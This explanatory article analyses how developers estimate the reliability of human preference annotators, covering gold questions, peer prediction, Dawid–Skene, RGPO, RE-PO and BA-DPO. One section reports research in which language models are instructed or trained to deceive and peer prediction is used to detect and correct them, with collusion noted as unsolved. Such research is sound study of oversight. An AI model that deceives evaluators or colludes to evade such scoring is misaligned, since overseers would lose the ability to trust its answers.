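Developers test annotators by mixing gold questions, which are items with known answers, into their work. Suppose a test has ten gold questions, each with two options, and a pass mark of eight. Someone who guesses every answer has a 5.5% chance of passing, because 56 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers have at least eight right (45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten). An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of failing.

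| Test | Guessers who pass | Annotators right 80% of the time who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, pass mark 8 | 5.5% | 32.2% |
| 10 questions, pass mark 7 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 40 questions, pass mark 27 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The value of the first test depends on how many guessers apply. If 100 of 1,000 applicants guess and the other 900 are right 80% of the time, the test rejects about 95 guessers and 290 competent annotators. Almost everyone who passes is competent, but so are three-quarters of those rejected. Lowering the pass mark rejects fewer competent annotators but lets in more guessers. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of mistake, and developers can do this with little added burden by spreading the questions over weeks of ordinary work. They can also infer reliability from overlapping labels, without gold questions.

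A test can detect only the errors its questions bring out. An annotator who always picks the longer response gets full marks if the correct response is the longer one in all ten questions, but gets only five right and fails if it is the shorter one in five of them. A developer worried about a preference for length, flattery or confident wording therefore needs gold questions in which the worse response has that feature.

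### Why gold questions don't suit matters of taste

Gold questions work well when the correct answer doesn't depend on the annotator's values. For example, an annotator who prefers the response naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president has made a mistake.

Matters of taste have no correct answer, and a developer who supplies one will usually supply the majority's. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others prefer a secular one. Suppose a test has ten such questions, always treats the secular reply as correct, and has a pass mark of eight. A thoughtful annotator who prefers the religious reply in 70% of cases would pass only 0.2% of the time, far less often than someone flipping a coin.

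In the survey, one of the four responses to each prompt was Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. If a developer had used the default as the gold answer in such a test, the average American would unfairly have looked much more reliable than the average Indian.

Meta avoided this by checking only relevance in its attention tests, but that makes the tests very easy. They can catch someone who clicks without reading, but not someone who reads the first line of each response and picks the one with the neatest formatting.

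### Scoring annotators against one another

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when no answer key exists. It scores each annotator by comparing his or her labels with those of others. Rewarding simple agreement would be a mistake, because annotators could reach 100% by always choosing the first response. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe an established method that corrects for this. With two options, it can be written as:

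score = (agreement on a shared item) − (agreement across different items)

The first term is how often two annotators, Alice and Bob, give the same label to the same preference pair. The second is how often Alice's label on one pair matches Bob's label on a different pair. Because the two pairs are unrelated, these matches come from habits such as favoring the first position.

The table applies the formula to items where the better response is equally likely to appear first or second. In the last row, the longer response is also equally likely to appear in either position.

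| What all the annotators do | Agreement on a shared item | Agreement across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge honestly and are right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The score is essentially the numerator of Cohen's kappa, used as a payment. Like kappa, it is higher when annotators share a shortcut, such as judging by length, than when they judge honestly.

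Truthfulness here means that if everyone else reports honestly, an annotator earns the most on average by also reporting honestly. This holds only if annotators judge many similar, independent items and their honest labels are positively correlated. When there are more than two possible labels, the developer must also know or estimate which labels tend to occur together.

Positive correlation is plausible for factual items but may not hold for matters of taste. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the secular response, 20% always prefer the religious one, and the responses appear in random order. An honest member of the majority scores 0.3 on average, and an honest member of the minority scores −0.3. The minority member could raise this to 0.3 by pretending to agree with the majority. Peer prediction would therefore reward annotators for hiding the differences that Community Alignment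 was designed to record.

Payment must also rise in proportion to the score. Companies often prefer to pay a bonus to everyone above a threshold, which can make honesty the worse choice. Suppose two annotators share two items, and the company pays a bonus to anyone who scores zero or higher. An annotator who always chooses the first response scores exactly zero and always gets the bonus. One who judges honestly and is right 80% of the time averages 0.18 but scores below zero, and so misses the bonus, about 5% of the time.

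Zhang, Pennock and colleagues discuss a simple remedy, turning the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. Scores run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0 gives a 50% chance and an average of 0.18 gives 59%. Honesty is again the best choice for anyone who wants the prize, but luck now matters much more than effort. The researchers' preferred methods restore some of effort's influence, for example by holding many small lotteries on separate groups of items.

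### Occasional checks against a trusted judge

All peer prediction methods have stable outcomes in which nobody does the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem with peer grading of essays in mind. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance. Every grader sees the same features, so graders can use them to coordinate their grades.

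Earlier researchers had designed methods in which every grader earns at least as much when all report honestly as in any other stable outcome. Gao and colleagues showed that these designs assume each grader has only one piece of private information about each essay. Once graders can also see an easy-to-check feature, their reports alone do not reveal which of the two they are reporting. Gao and colleagues proved that for any method that relies only on reports and works without advance knowledge of how graders' observations are related, there are situations in which all graders are better off using the easy-to-check feature. In some earlier experiments people reported honestly, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

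Gao and colleagues' alternative is to pay a flat rate for most items and occasionally compare a grader's answer with that of a trusted judge. If p is the share of items checked, careful work is worthwhile once

p × (expected reward for careful work on a checked item − expected reward for the best lazy answer) ≥ cost of the effort

Suppose careful reading costs an annotator 6 cents' worth of effort per item, and each point of the score above, now measured against a trusted judge, earns $5. If the annotator is right 80% of the time and the judge 90%, they agree on 74% of items, for a score of 0.24 and an expected reward of $1.20 per checked item. Choosing by length earns nothing on average if length is unrelated to quality. Checking 5% of items is then enough to cover the effort of careful reading, since 5% of $1.20 is 6 cents.

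If the developer replaces the flat rate with peer prediction at the same $5 a point while everyone is choosing the longer response, an annotator who starts judging honestly gives up $2.50 on each unchecked item. The developer would have to check about 69% of items to make it worthwhile for that annotator to switch. Even for everyone to earn as much by judging honestly as by all choosing the longer response, the developer would have to check 59%.

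Gao and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. They showed that, under mild conditions, adding any suitable peer prediction method they knew of never reduces the number of checks required and can increase it. Flat pay with checks also gives a stronger guarantee, because careful work is then an annotator's best choice whatever the others do.

The result is theoretical, though the authors had earlier used a similar grading system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well. It assumes that rewards are free, which is true of grade points but not of wages. It also requires unbiased judges. A judge who likes long answers would reward annotators for liking them too, and on matters of taste it is hard to decide who the trusted judge would be.

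### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have since applied peer prediction to language models, which can compare whole written answers as well as labels. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question and use another model, called the expert, to compare the answers. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first unaided and then after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is

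log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where the source is the model being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source earns log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, the source loses about 0.7. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

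The first of the paper's two theorems adapts an existing result to show that when all the models share the same prior beliefs about the answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average payoff. It assumes each model has one private answer to report, the kind of assumption Gao and colleagues had criticized.

The second theorem, which is new, allows beliefs to differ if they come from one common population and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that with probability 1 − δ no model can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. A sufficient condition is that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

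(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far beliefs differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, with I₀ and L₀ set to 1, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from this theorem.

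The participants in that experiment were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then applied DPO to 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having either the small expert or a 7B model judge the answers directly.

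A separate test measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. Peer prediction takes roughly twice as much computing time or more.

These results are encouraging for cases where nobody can check the answers, but they involve no human annotators. In the training experiment, only one of the four copies had instructions to deceive. The theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone. Collusion, the main worry with human annotators who share a shortcut, remains an open problem.

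### Annotators who use language models

Handing the work to a chatbot is a modern version of the shared shortcut. Meta removed annotators whom it suspected of using AI tools to write their justifications, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues do not report how many there were or how the auditors identified them. The removals therefore do not show how common the practice is or how often it goes unnoticed.

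Attention tests like Meta's offer little protection in principle against annotators who use chatbots, because a current language model can easily tell a science essay from a recipe. Measures of agreement could make matters worse. If many annotators used the same chatbot and it always gave the same labels, they would agree 100% of the time and, on balanced items, get a peer prediction score of 0.50. One chatbot's labels would then be counted as many independent opinions.

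The harm this does depends on the task. On a factual item, the chatbot may well be more accurate than the annotator, and gold questions would show whether it was. But its answer replaces the opinion the developer paid for when the task is a matter of taste. If chatbots also lean toward secular values when choosing between responses, as the 21 models did when writing them, their labels would bring back the uniformity that Meta was trying to avoid.

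Removing annotators suspected of using a chatbot can discard honest labels along with the artificial text. An annotator in Brazil or France might hold a genuine preference but ask a chatbot for help with the wording because they struggle to explain it in English. Accepting justifications in the annotator's own language would remove that reason, though auditing them would cost more.

### Time pressure and unclear standards

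Careful annotators also make mistakes when they don't have enough time or don't know how the company will judge their work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The organizers recruited people through social media and worker networks and were campaigning for better conditions, so the percentages may not represent the whole workforce. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbot responses.

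Of these workers, 69% had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described having five minutes to read and grade an essay and write feedback. A worker at Telus, a contractor, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Some said they never learned why the company had rejected their work, which made it hard to improve.

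Flawed reviews and incomplete guidelines can make a competent annotator look unreliable. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response, and that managers discouraged appeals and advised raising the average with more good work. A rater in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy, but its guidelines did not cover many of the AI responses raters saw.

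Time pressure can also turn random mistakes into shared bias. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time when they can read everything, but 30% of pairs are too long to read within the time limit. On those pairs, everyone picks the longer response, which is better only half the time. Accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, but agreement between two annotators rises from 68% to about 78%, and their peer prediction score rises from 0.18 to about 0.28, because they use the same shortcut on the same pairs. If the two responses in every pair were equally good, annotators would pick the longer one 65% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to score it about 0.6 higher on average.

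Gold questions could reveal the drop in accuracy if they included long pairs in which the shorter response was better. But removing the annotators who failed would not help, since their replacements would face the same time limit. A developer who suspects that the time limit is the cause could have different people judge the same long pairs with and without it. If the longer response wins more often under the limit, the developer should change the limit before replacing the annotators.

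## MultiPref: estimating how reliable each annotator is

If several people judge every item and the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability without gold questions. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) describes MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets with annotator identities. MultiPref, released by the Allen Institute for AI, contains 10,461 comparisons of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison, for a total of 41,844 judgments by 227 annotators, an average of about 184 each.

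Annotator identifiers let a developer check how often the dissenter in a three-to-one vote disagrees with colleagues on other pairs. A dissenter who nearly always agrees with them may have noticed an error that the other three missed, while one who agrees no more often than chance was probably guessing.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Scoring annotators requires the correct labels, but working out those labels requires knowing which annotators are reliable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard solution to this problem in 1979. Their method estimates the labels, scores the annotators against them, uses the scores to improve the labels, and repeats.

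Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference pairs with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. (Letters are safer here than the paper's numerical codes, since it uses +1 for B in one place and for A in another.) Every pair has a hidden correct label, and every annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table of nine probabilities:

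C_j(t, k) = P(annotator j gives label k, when the correct label is t)

The diagonal holds the chances of giving the correct label. The other cells show which mistakes the annotator tends to make. For example, someone who avoids taking sides will have high values in the tie column even for pairs where one response is clearly better. The method also estimates π(t), the overall share of pairs whose correct label is t.

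It then alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation–maximization:

1. **Estimate the labels.** For each pair i, calculate the probability γ_i(t) that the correct label is t, given the labels y_ij that its annotators gave:

   γ_i(t) = π(t) × ∏_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s [π(s) × ∏_j C_j(s, y_ij)]

2. **Estimate the annotators.** Recalculate each confusion matrix from the pairs that the annotator judged, and each π(t) as the average of γ_i(t) over all pairs:

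   C_j(t, k) = Σ_i γ_i(t) × [1 if y_ij = k, otherwise 0] / Σ_i γ_i(t)

In the second step, a pair that is 70% likely to be a win for A counts as 0.7 of a win for A. The share of votes for each label is a natural starting point. Every round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the procedure can converge to a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

A simpler case shows how agreement alone can reveal reliability. Suppose there are two equally common labels and three annotators, who are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and make independent errors. For any two of them,

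2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

If they are right 90%, 80% and 55% of the time, the first two agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 54%, and the second and third on 53%. A developer who knows only these agreement rates has three equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.08 / 0.06 = 0.64, so the first annotator is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Both answers fit, because annotators who were right 10%, 20% and 45% of the time would agree at the same rates. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that annotators usually do better than chance.

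The developer also has to assume that annotators' errors are independent, which isn't true if they share a shortcut. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer response, a third judges honestly and is right 80% of the time, and length is unrelated to quality. The first two agree with each other 100% of the time and with the third 50% of the time. The best fit then gives the first two a reliability of 100% and the third 50%, the same as a coin flip, so the method treats the longer response as the correct one.

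### Overturning a majority

When the assumptions hold, the method can improve on a majority vote. Suppose the annotators who are right 90%, 80% and 55% of the time split on a pair, with the first choosing A and the other two choosing B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, then

P(A is correct) = (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.55) = 0.081 / 0.125 ≈ 0.65

The lone annotator is probably right, so the label becomes A. In effect, each vote counts in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the first annotator, 1.39 for the second and only 0.20 for the third.

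The result depends on fairly precise estimates. If the third annotator were right 70% of the time, the probability of A would drop to 49% and the majority would win.

The probability that the lone annotator is right also depends on the prior odds. When Huang and colleagues counted every MultiPref vote equally, one side won 59.5% of the pairs and the other 28.2%, or about 2.1 to 1. With those prior odds, the lone annotator would be right with probability 80% when choosing the favoured side but only 47% when choosing the other. Using this prior is reasonable if stronger models more often wrote the responses on the favoured side, but if annotators simply tend to choose one position, it reinforces that bias.

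### From reliability scores to training weights

Huang and colleagues presented their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. RGPO gives each pair its most probable label under Dawid–Skene, drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie, and trains on the rest. It assigns each remaining pair a weight and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by it.

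To calculate the weight, RGPO reduces each confusion matrix to one reliability score, the average of its diagonal. It then takes the votes for A or B, ignores ties, and finds the share P of the vote that went to A, counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's score. The weight is

½ × (1 + tanh(s/λ)), where s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The agreement measure s is 1 when all the votes go one way and 0 when they split evenly, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. For four equally reliable annotators and the default λ of 1, the formula gives these weights:

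| Votes | Agreement measure s | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An evenly split pair therefore keeps a weight of one half whatever λ is, because tanh(0) is 0. A unanimous pair can never count more than twice as much. In one example from the paper, four annotators split two to two on which response gave better advice about keeping food warm, but RGPO labels the pair a win for A and keeps it in the training data.

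Ignoring ties can also make agreement look stronger than it is. If two annotators choose A and two call it a tie, only the votes for A count, so the pair gets the same weight as a unanimous one unless Dawid–Skene labels it a tie.

Averaging the diagonal penalizes annotators who avoid calling ties. An annotator who never calls a tie, but picks the better response 90% of the time when there is one, has a diagonal of 0.9, 0 and 0.9 and a score of 0.60, below MultiPref's average of 0.646. Someone who is right 65% of the time for each of the three labels scores higher, despite being much less useful for identifying the better response.

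### How much RGPO improved the model

Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on two benchmarks in which a language model acts as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and compares each answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and uses an older version of GPT-4 for comparison. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on MultiPref, were:

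| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.28% | 36.90% |
| DPO on majority labels | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| The same, without low-confidence judgments | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| RGPO's weights without its label estimates | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| RGPO's label estimates without its weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

RGPO added 2.75 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 5.3 and 6.8 from DPO itself. Most of the gain came from the new labels. The weights alone barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score.

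Filtering judgments by annotators' own confidence was less effective, partly because they reported being absolutely or fairly confident in 96% of them. Dropping the rest removed only 1,712 of the 41,844 judgments.

Better labels may not fully explain the gain. Under RGPO, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%, which cut the training data from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. Huang and colleagues interpret the removed pairs as ambiguous ones on which a simple vote had forced a decision. If so, the gain might come from dropping contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing which annotators are reliable. To separate the two effects, they could have dropped the same number of pairs based only on how the votes split. They also report that RGPO cut training time per epoch by about 19% and credit its focus on high-quality signals, but the training set was also about 19% smaller, which would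 explain the saving by itself.

Across six values of λ from 0.5 to 3, the length-controlled win rate varied between 36.07% and 39.08% with no steady trend. That range is about as wide as the gain itself, which is another reason for caution. The best result came at λ = 3, where the weights run only from 0.50 to 0.66 and so hardly distinguish one pair from another. The paper lists a single random seed, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

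Some scores also fell. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the Arena-Hard win rate dropped from 78.20% to 77.10% under DPO, and from 81.30% to 80.90% under IPO, a variant of DPO. The drops are small, but the paper describes the improvements as consistent across all benchmarks. The largest gains came with SimPO, another variant, which Huang and colleagues found unstable on difficult data.

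A higher win rate shows that an automated judge chose the answers more often, which is only indirect evidence about the labels. A more direct test would be to ask trusted people to judge the pairs on which RGPO overturned the majority, without showing them either label.

### Annotators with few labels, or without names

Huang and colleagues found that most of the MultiPref annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, and so few labels are weak evidence of ability. Even with only two possible labels, an annotator who is right 80% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting at most two out of five right. With three labels the problem is worse, because each confusion matrix has six free values to estimate and an annotator with five judgments may never have seen a pair whose correct label is a tie.

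A developer who dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mostly dismiss newcomers. Pulling each estimate toward the group average, more strongly for people with fewer labels, would reduce the problem. Even a careful annotator can get a precise low score after a run of difficult pairs, because the confusion matrix doesn't account for difficulty separately. A low score can also reflect unusual values, and annotators in the minority may be right about their own values.

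NVIDIA did not publish annotator identifiers for HelpSteer2, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, treating all the first ratings as one annotator's work, all the second ratings as another's, and so on. This produced six "annotators" for a dataset that about 1,000 people had rated. The six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

The first three positions had higher and less variable ratings, while the fourth and fifth showed larger gaps between the two responses. Huang and colleagues take these differences as a sign that the stand-ins capture real variation in annotation. But NVIDIA had requested a fourth and fifth rating only when the first three differed widely. If the list keeps the ratings in the order they arrived, the last two positions include only responses with that level of disagreement, and the differences may have nothing to do with who rated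 them.

RGPO still improved most results on HelpSteer2, but the baseline was weak. Ordinary DPO on this data lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 30.28% to 28.78%, and RGPO raised it to 31.82%. Since the stand-ins don't identify people, this improvement can't show that estimating individual reliability works.

### RE-PO: the language model as a second opinion

RGPO estimates reliability once, before training. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) updates the estimate during training and also checks labels against the language model's own judgment. This makes it possible to question a label even when only one person judged the pair.

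Let η be an annotator's estimated reliability, and let p be the probability that the current model assigns to the annotator's choice, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as DPO. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training uses w as a soft label, treating the pair as a win for the chosen response with weight w and for the rejected response with weight 1 − w. The annotator's reliability is the average of w over their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues start every annotator at 0.9 and move the estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest average each time the annotator's labels come up.

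RE-PO weakens ordinary DPO's strong response to surprising labels, some of which are mistakes. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9:

| Model's score gap in favour of the annotator's choice | w | Push toward that choice under DPO (1 − p) | Push under RE-PO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| −4 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

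Under the formula, w is larger than p as long as η is above 0.5, so a label with a low w still pushes the model toward the annotator's choice, but weakly enough for other pairs to outweigh it. Cao and colleagues describe a stronger effect, writing that a low w flips the direction of training toward the true preference.

One suspicious label concerned a prompt that called for a single number between 1 and 14. Both responses gave the right number. The preferred one then added a long series of unrelated problems, several with wrong answers, while the other added a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% probability that this label was correct.

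On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 28.8% to 31.8%. A second judge model gave similar gains, so they are less likely to depend on the choice of judge. The gain for Llama is larger than RGPO's, but the two papers used different training settings, so the results aren't directly comparable.

RE-PO is also sensitive to its settings. On another dataset, Mistral had a win rate of 35.5% when trained with an initial annotator reliability of 0.9, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO. Initial values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. Cao and colleagues used the best-performing value in their main experiments and evaluated it on the same benchmark, so the seven-point gain is probably overstated.

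Unlike RGPO, RE-PO treats annotators with few labels as reliable by default, because 59% of an annotator's score still comes from the starting value after five updates. This is more lenient toward new annotators, but it also delays the detection of careless ones.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that with a badly misaligned model, the method could assign high confidence to incorrect labels. This could happen during training if annotators share a bias. For example, if most annotators favour long responses, the model learns to favour them too, and an annotator who correctly prefers a short response then looks unreliable. In their controlled experiments, RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, but the researchers used artificial noise as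 the errors, so they did not test the effect of a shared bias.

### BA-DPO: estimating biases instead of reliability

A single reliability score can't distinguish an annotator who is careless from one who reads attentively but likes long answers. Even a full confusion matrix won't show a preference for length, because the longer response is sometimes A and sometimes B. Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), estimates such preferences directly. The developer names a feature, and each annotator k gets a number θ_k for how strongly he or she favours it:

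P(k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k × (δ(A) − δ(B)))

Here δ is 1 for a response that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't. Training fits the language model and the biases together, and the developer discards the biases afterwards.

Suppose an annotator has a length bias of 1 and the model scores two responses equally. If the annotator chooses the longer response, the label has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the choice. If the annotator chooses the shorter one, the weight is 0.73. When the responses are about equally long, the bias can't have affected the choice, so the weight is 0.50, the same as in ordinary DPO.

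Ferrara and colleagues applied this to MultiPref after removing ties, and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. About 59% of the remaining judgments included a long response, which won 73% of the time. DPO lengthened a small Qwen model's answers from 289 tokens to 385. BA-DPO brought them down to between 335 and 341, removing about half of the increase, as it also did for an 8B Llama model.

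Since some of that increase may be legitimate, Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each trained model predicted annotators' choices on new pairs. A model that has learned the length bias should predict these choices better when the two responses differ in length than when they don't. For the small model, this advantage was 12.6 percentage points after DPO and between 0 and 2 after BA-DPO.

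Reducing the influence of outlying annotators did not have this effect. In a single run, Ferrara and colleagues adapted an earlier method that gives less weight to annotators whose choices the model predicts worst. The answers averaged 386 tokens, almost exactly as long as with ordinary DPO. Most annotators shared the bias, so it did not come from the ones who were given less weight.

Identifiers also mattered little for correcting a shared bias. BA-DPO removed 45% of the lengthening in the small model and 50% in the larger one when it used one bias value for all annotators, and 51% and 46% when it used individual values. The language model has no information about which annotator will read its answer, so it can learn only the preference they share. Individual estimates are still useful for checking annotators. In a simulation of 60 annotators with known biases toward certain names in signatures,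 the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95 or higher. This was a favourable test because the simulated votes followed the formula that BA-DPO assumes.

BA-DPO corrects for only the features that the developer specifies. The artificial annotators favoured both female-coded and black-coded names, and ordinary DPO raised the probability of each from about 50% to over 95%. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only gender, the probability of a black-coded name stayed at 99%, and BA-DPO removed 28% of the shift toward female-coded names, compared with 89% when they specified both features.

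### Why labels can't reveal a bias that everyone shares

Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels determine annotators' biases only up to a common offset. In any solution, subtracting a constant c from every annotator's bias and adding c to the reward of every response that has the feature leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If exactly one response has the feature, the two changes cancel. If both or neither have it, the gap between the responses stays the same.

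Suppose three annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 82%, 73% and 62% of the time. All of these explanations fit their choices equally well:

| Reward for being longer | Bias of annotator 1 | Bias of annotator 2 | Bias of annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, length has no value and every annotator is biased toward it. In the last row, length is valuable and the third annotator undervalues it. More labels from the same people would not help determine which row is correct.

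The labels do determine the differences between annotators, which are 0.5 in every row. When two people judge the same pair, the quality of the responses is the same for both, so a consistent difference in how often they choose the longer one must come from the annotators. To compare all the annotators, each must have judged pairs that differ in length, and chains of shared pairs must link them. Without those links, each separate group has its own unknown offset.

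The choice of row strongly affects the trained model, because training amplifies even a small reward for length. By default, BA-DPO stays close to the first row, because the language model starts training without having learned the annotators' preference, and the bias values adjust faster than the model does. On MultiPref, the shared length bias settled at about 0.8 for the small model. That figure depends partly on how the training works, since other splits between bias and reward would fit the labels equally well.

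A developer has to settle the offset with information from outside the labels. One option is to set a target, although length has no natural one. For names in signatures, Ferrara and colleagues chose equal rates, and a further round of training reduced one model's use of female-coded names from 96% of signatures to 50%.

They also suggest collecting a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased, though they have not tried it. When two responses are equally good, an annotator with a length bias of 1 chooses the longer one 73% of the time instead of 50%. A small set could be enough to detect this, since 100 judgments would estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points. But the developer would need other evidence that these people are unbiased, because their labels are as ambiguous as everyone else's.

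## Disagreement that is not error: the Diverging Preferences study

RGPO and RE-PO both assume that every preference pair has one correct label, an assumption that fails when annotators want different things from a response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and concluded that most disagreements came from differences in taste or interpretation. They also released the individual judgments behind both datasets, including those that NVIDIA had excluded from HelpSteer2.

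### How often preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues define a pair as having diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's annotators had labeled their preferences as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, the researchers compared the helpfulness scores that each annotator gave the two responses, treating a difference of 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

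These rates depend on the definition of disagreement and the number of annotators. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also counted pairs with only slight preferences on each side, and found opposing preferences in 45.6% of MultiPref. Disagreement is also more likely with more annotators, and MultiPref had four per pair while most HelpSteer2 responses had three.

Mistakes alone could produce such rates. Four annotators who each independently picked the worse response just under 12% of the time would disagree on 39% of pairs.

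### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, and drew up ten categories. A pair could belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
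| Style: length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Two kinds of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one response rejects the idea and the other lists ways | 16% | 0% |
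| Refusals: capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one response says it can't be evaluated and the other interprets it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, one response names Pollard's rho and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes | 14% | 24% |

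Three of the researchers then independently categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset by why annotators had disagreed, and their categorizations agreed only moderately. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Annotators could still have made mistakes in more than 25% of them, because the "errors" category covers flaws in the responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. A researcher can't detect a careless click from the text. If an annotator clicked on the 356-word necklace answer by accident, the researcher would probably attribute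 the disagreement to length.

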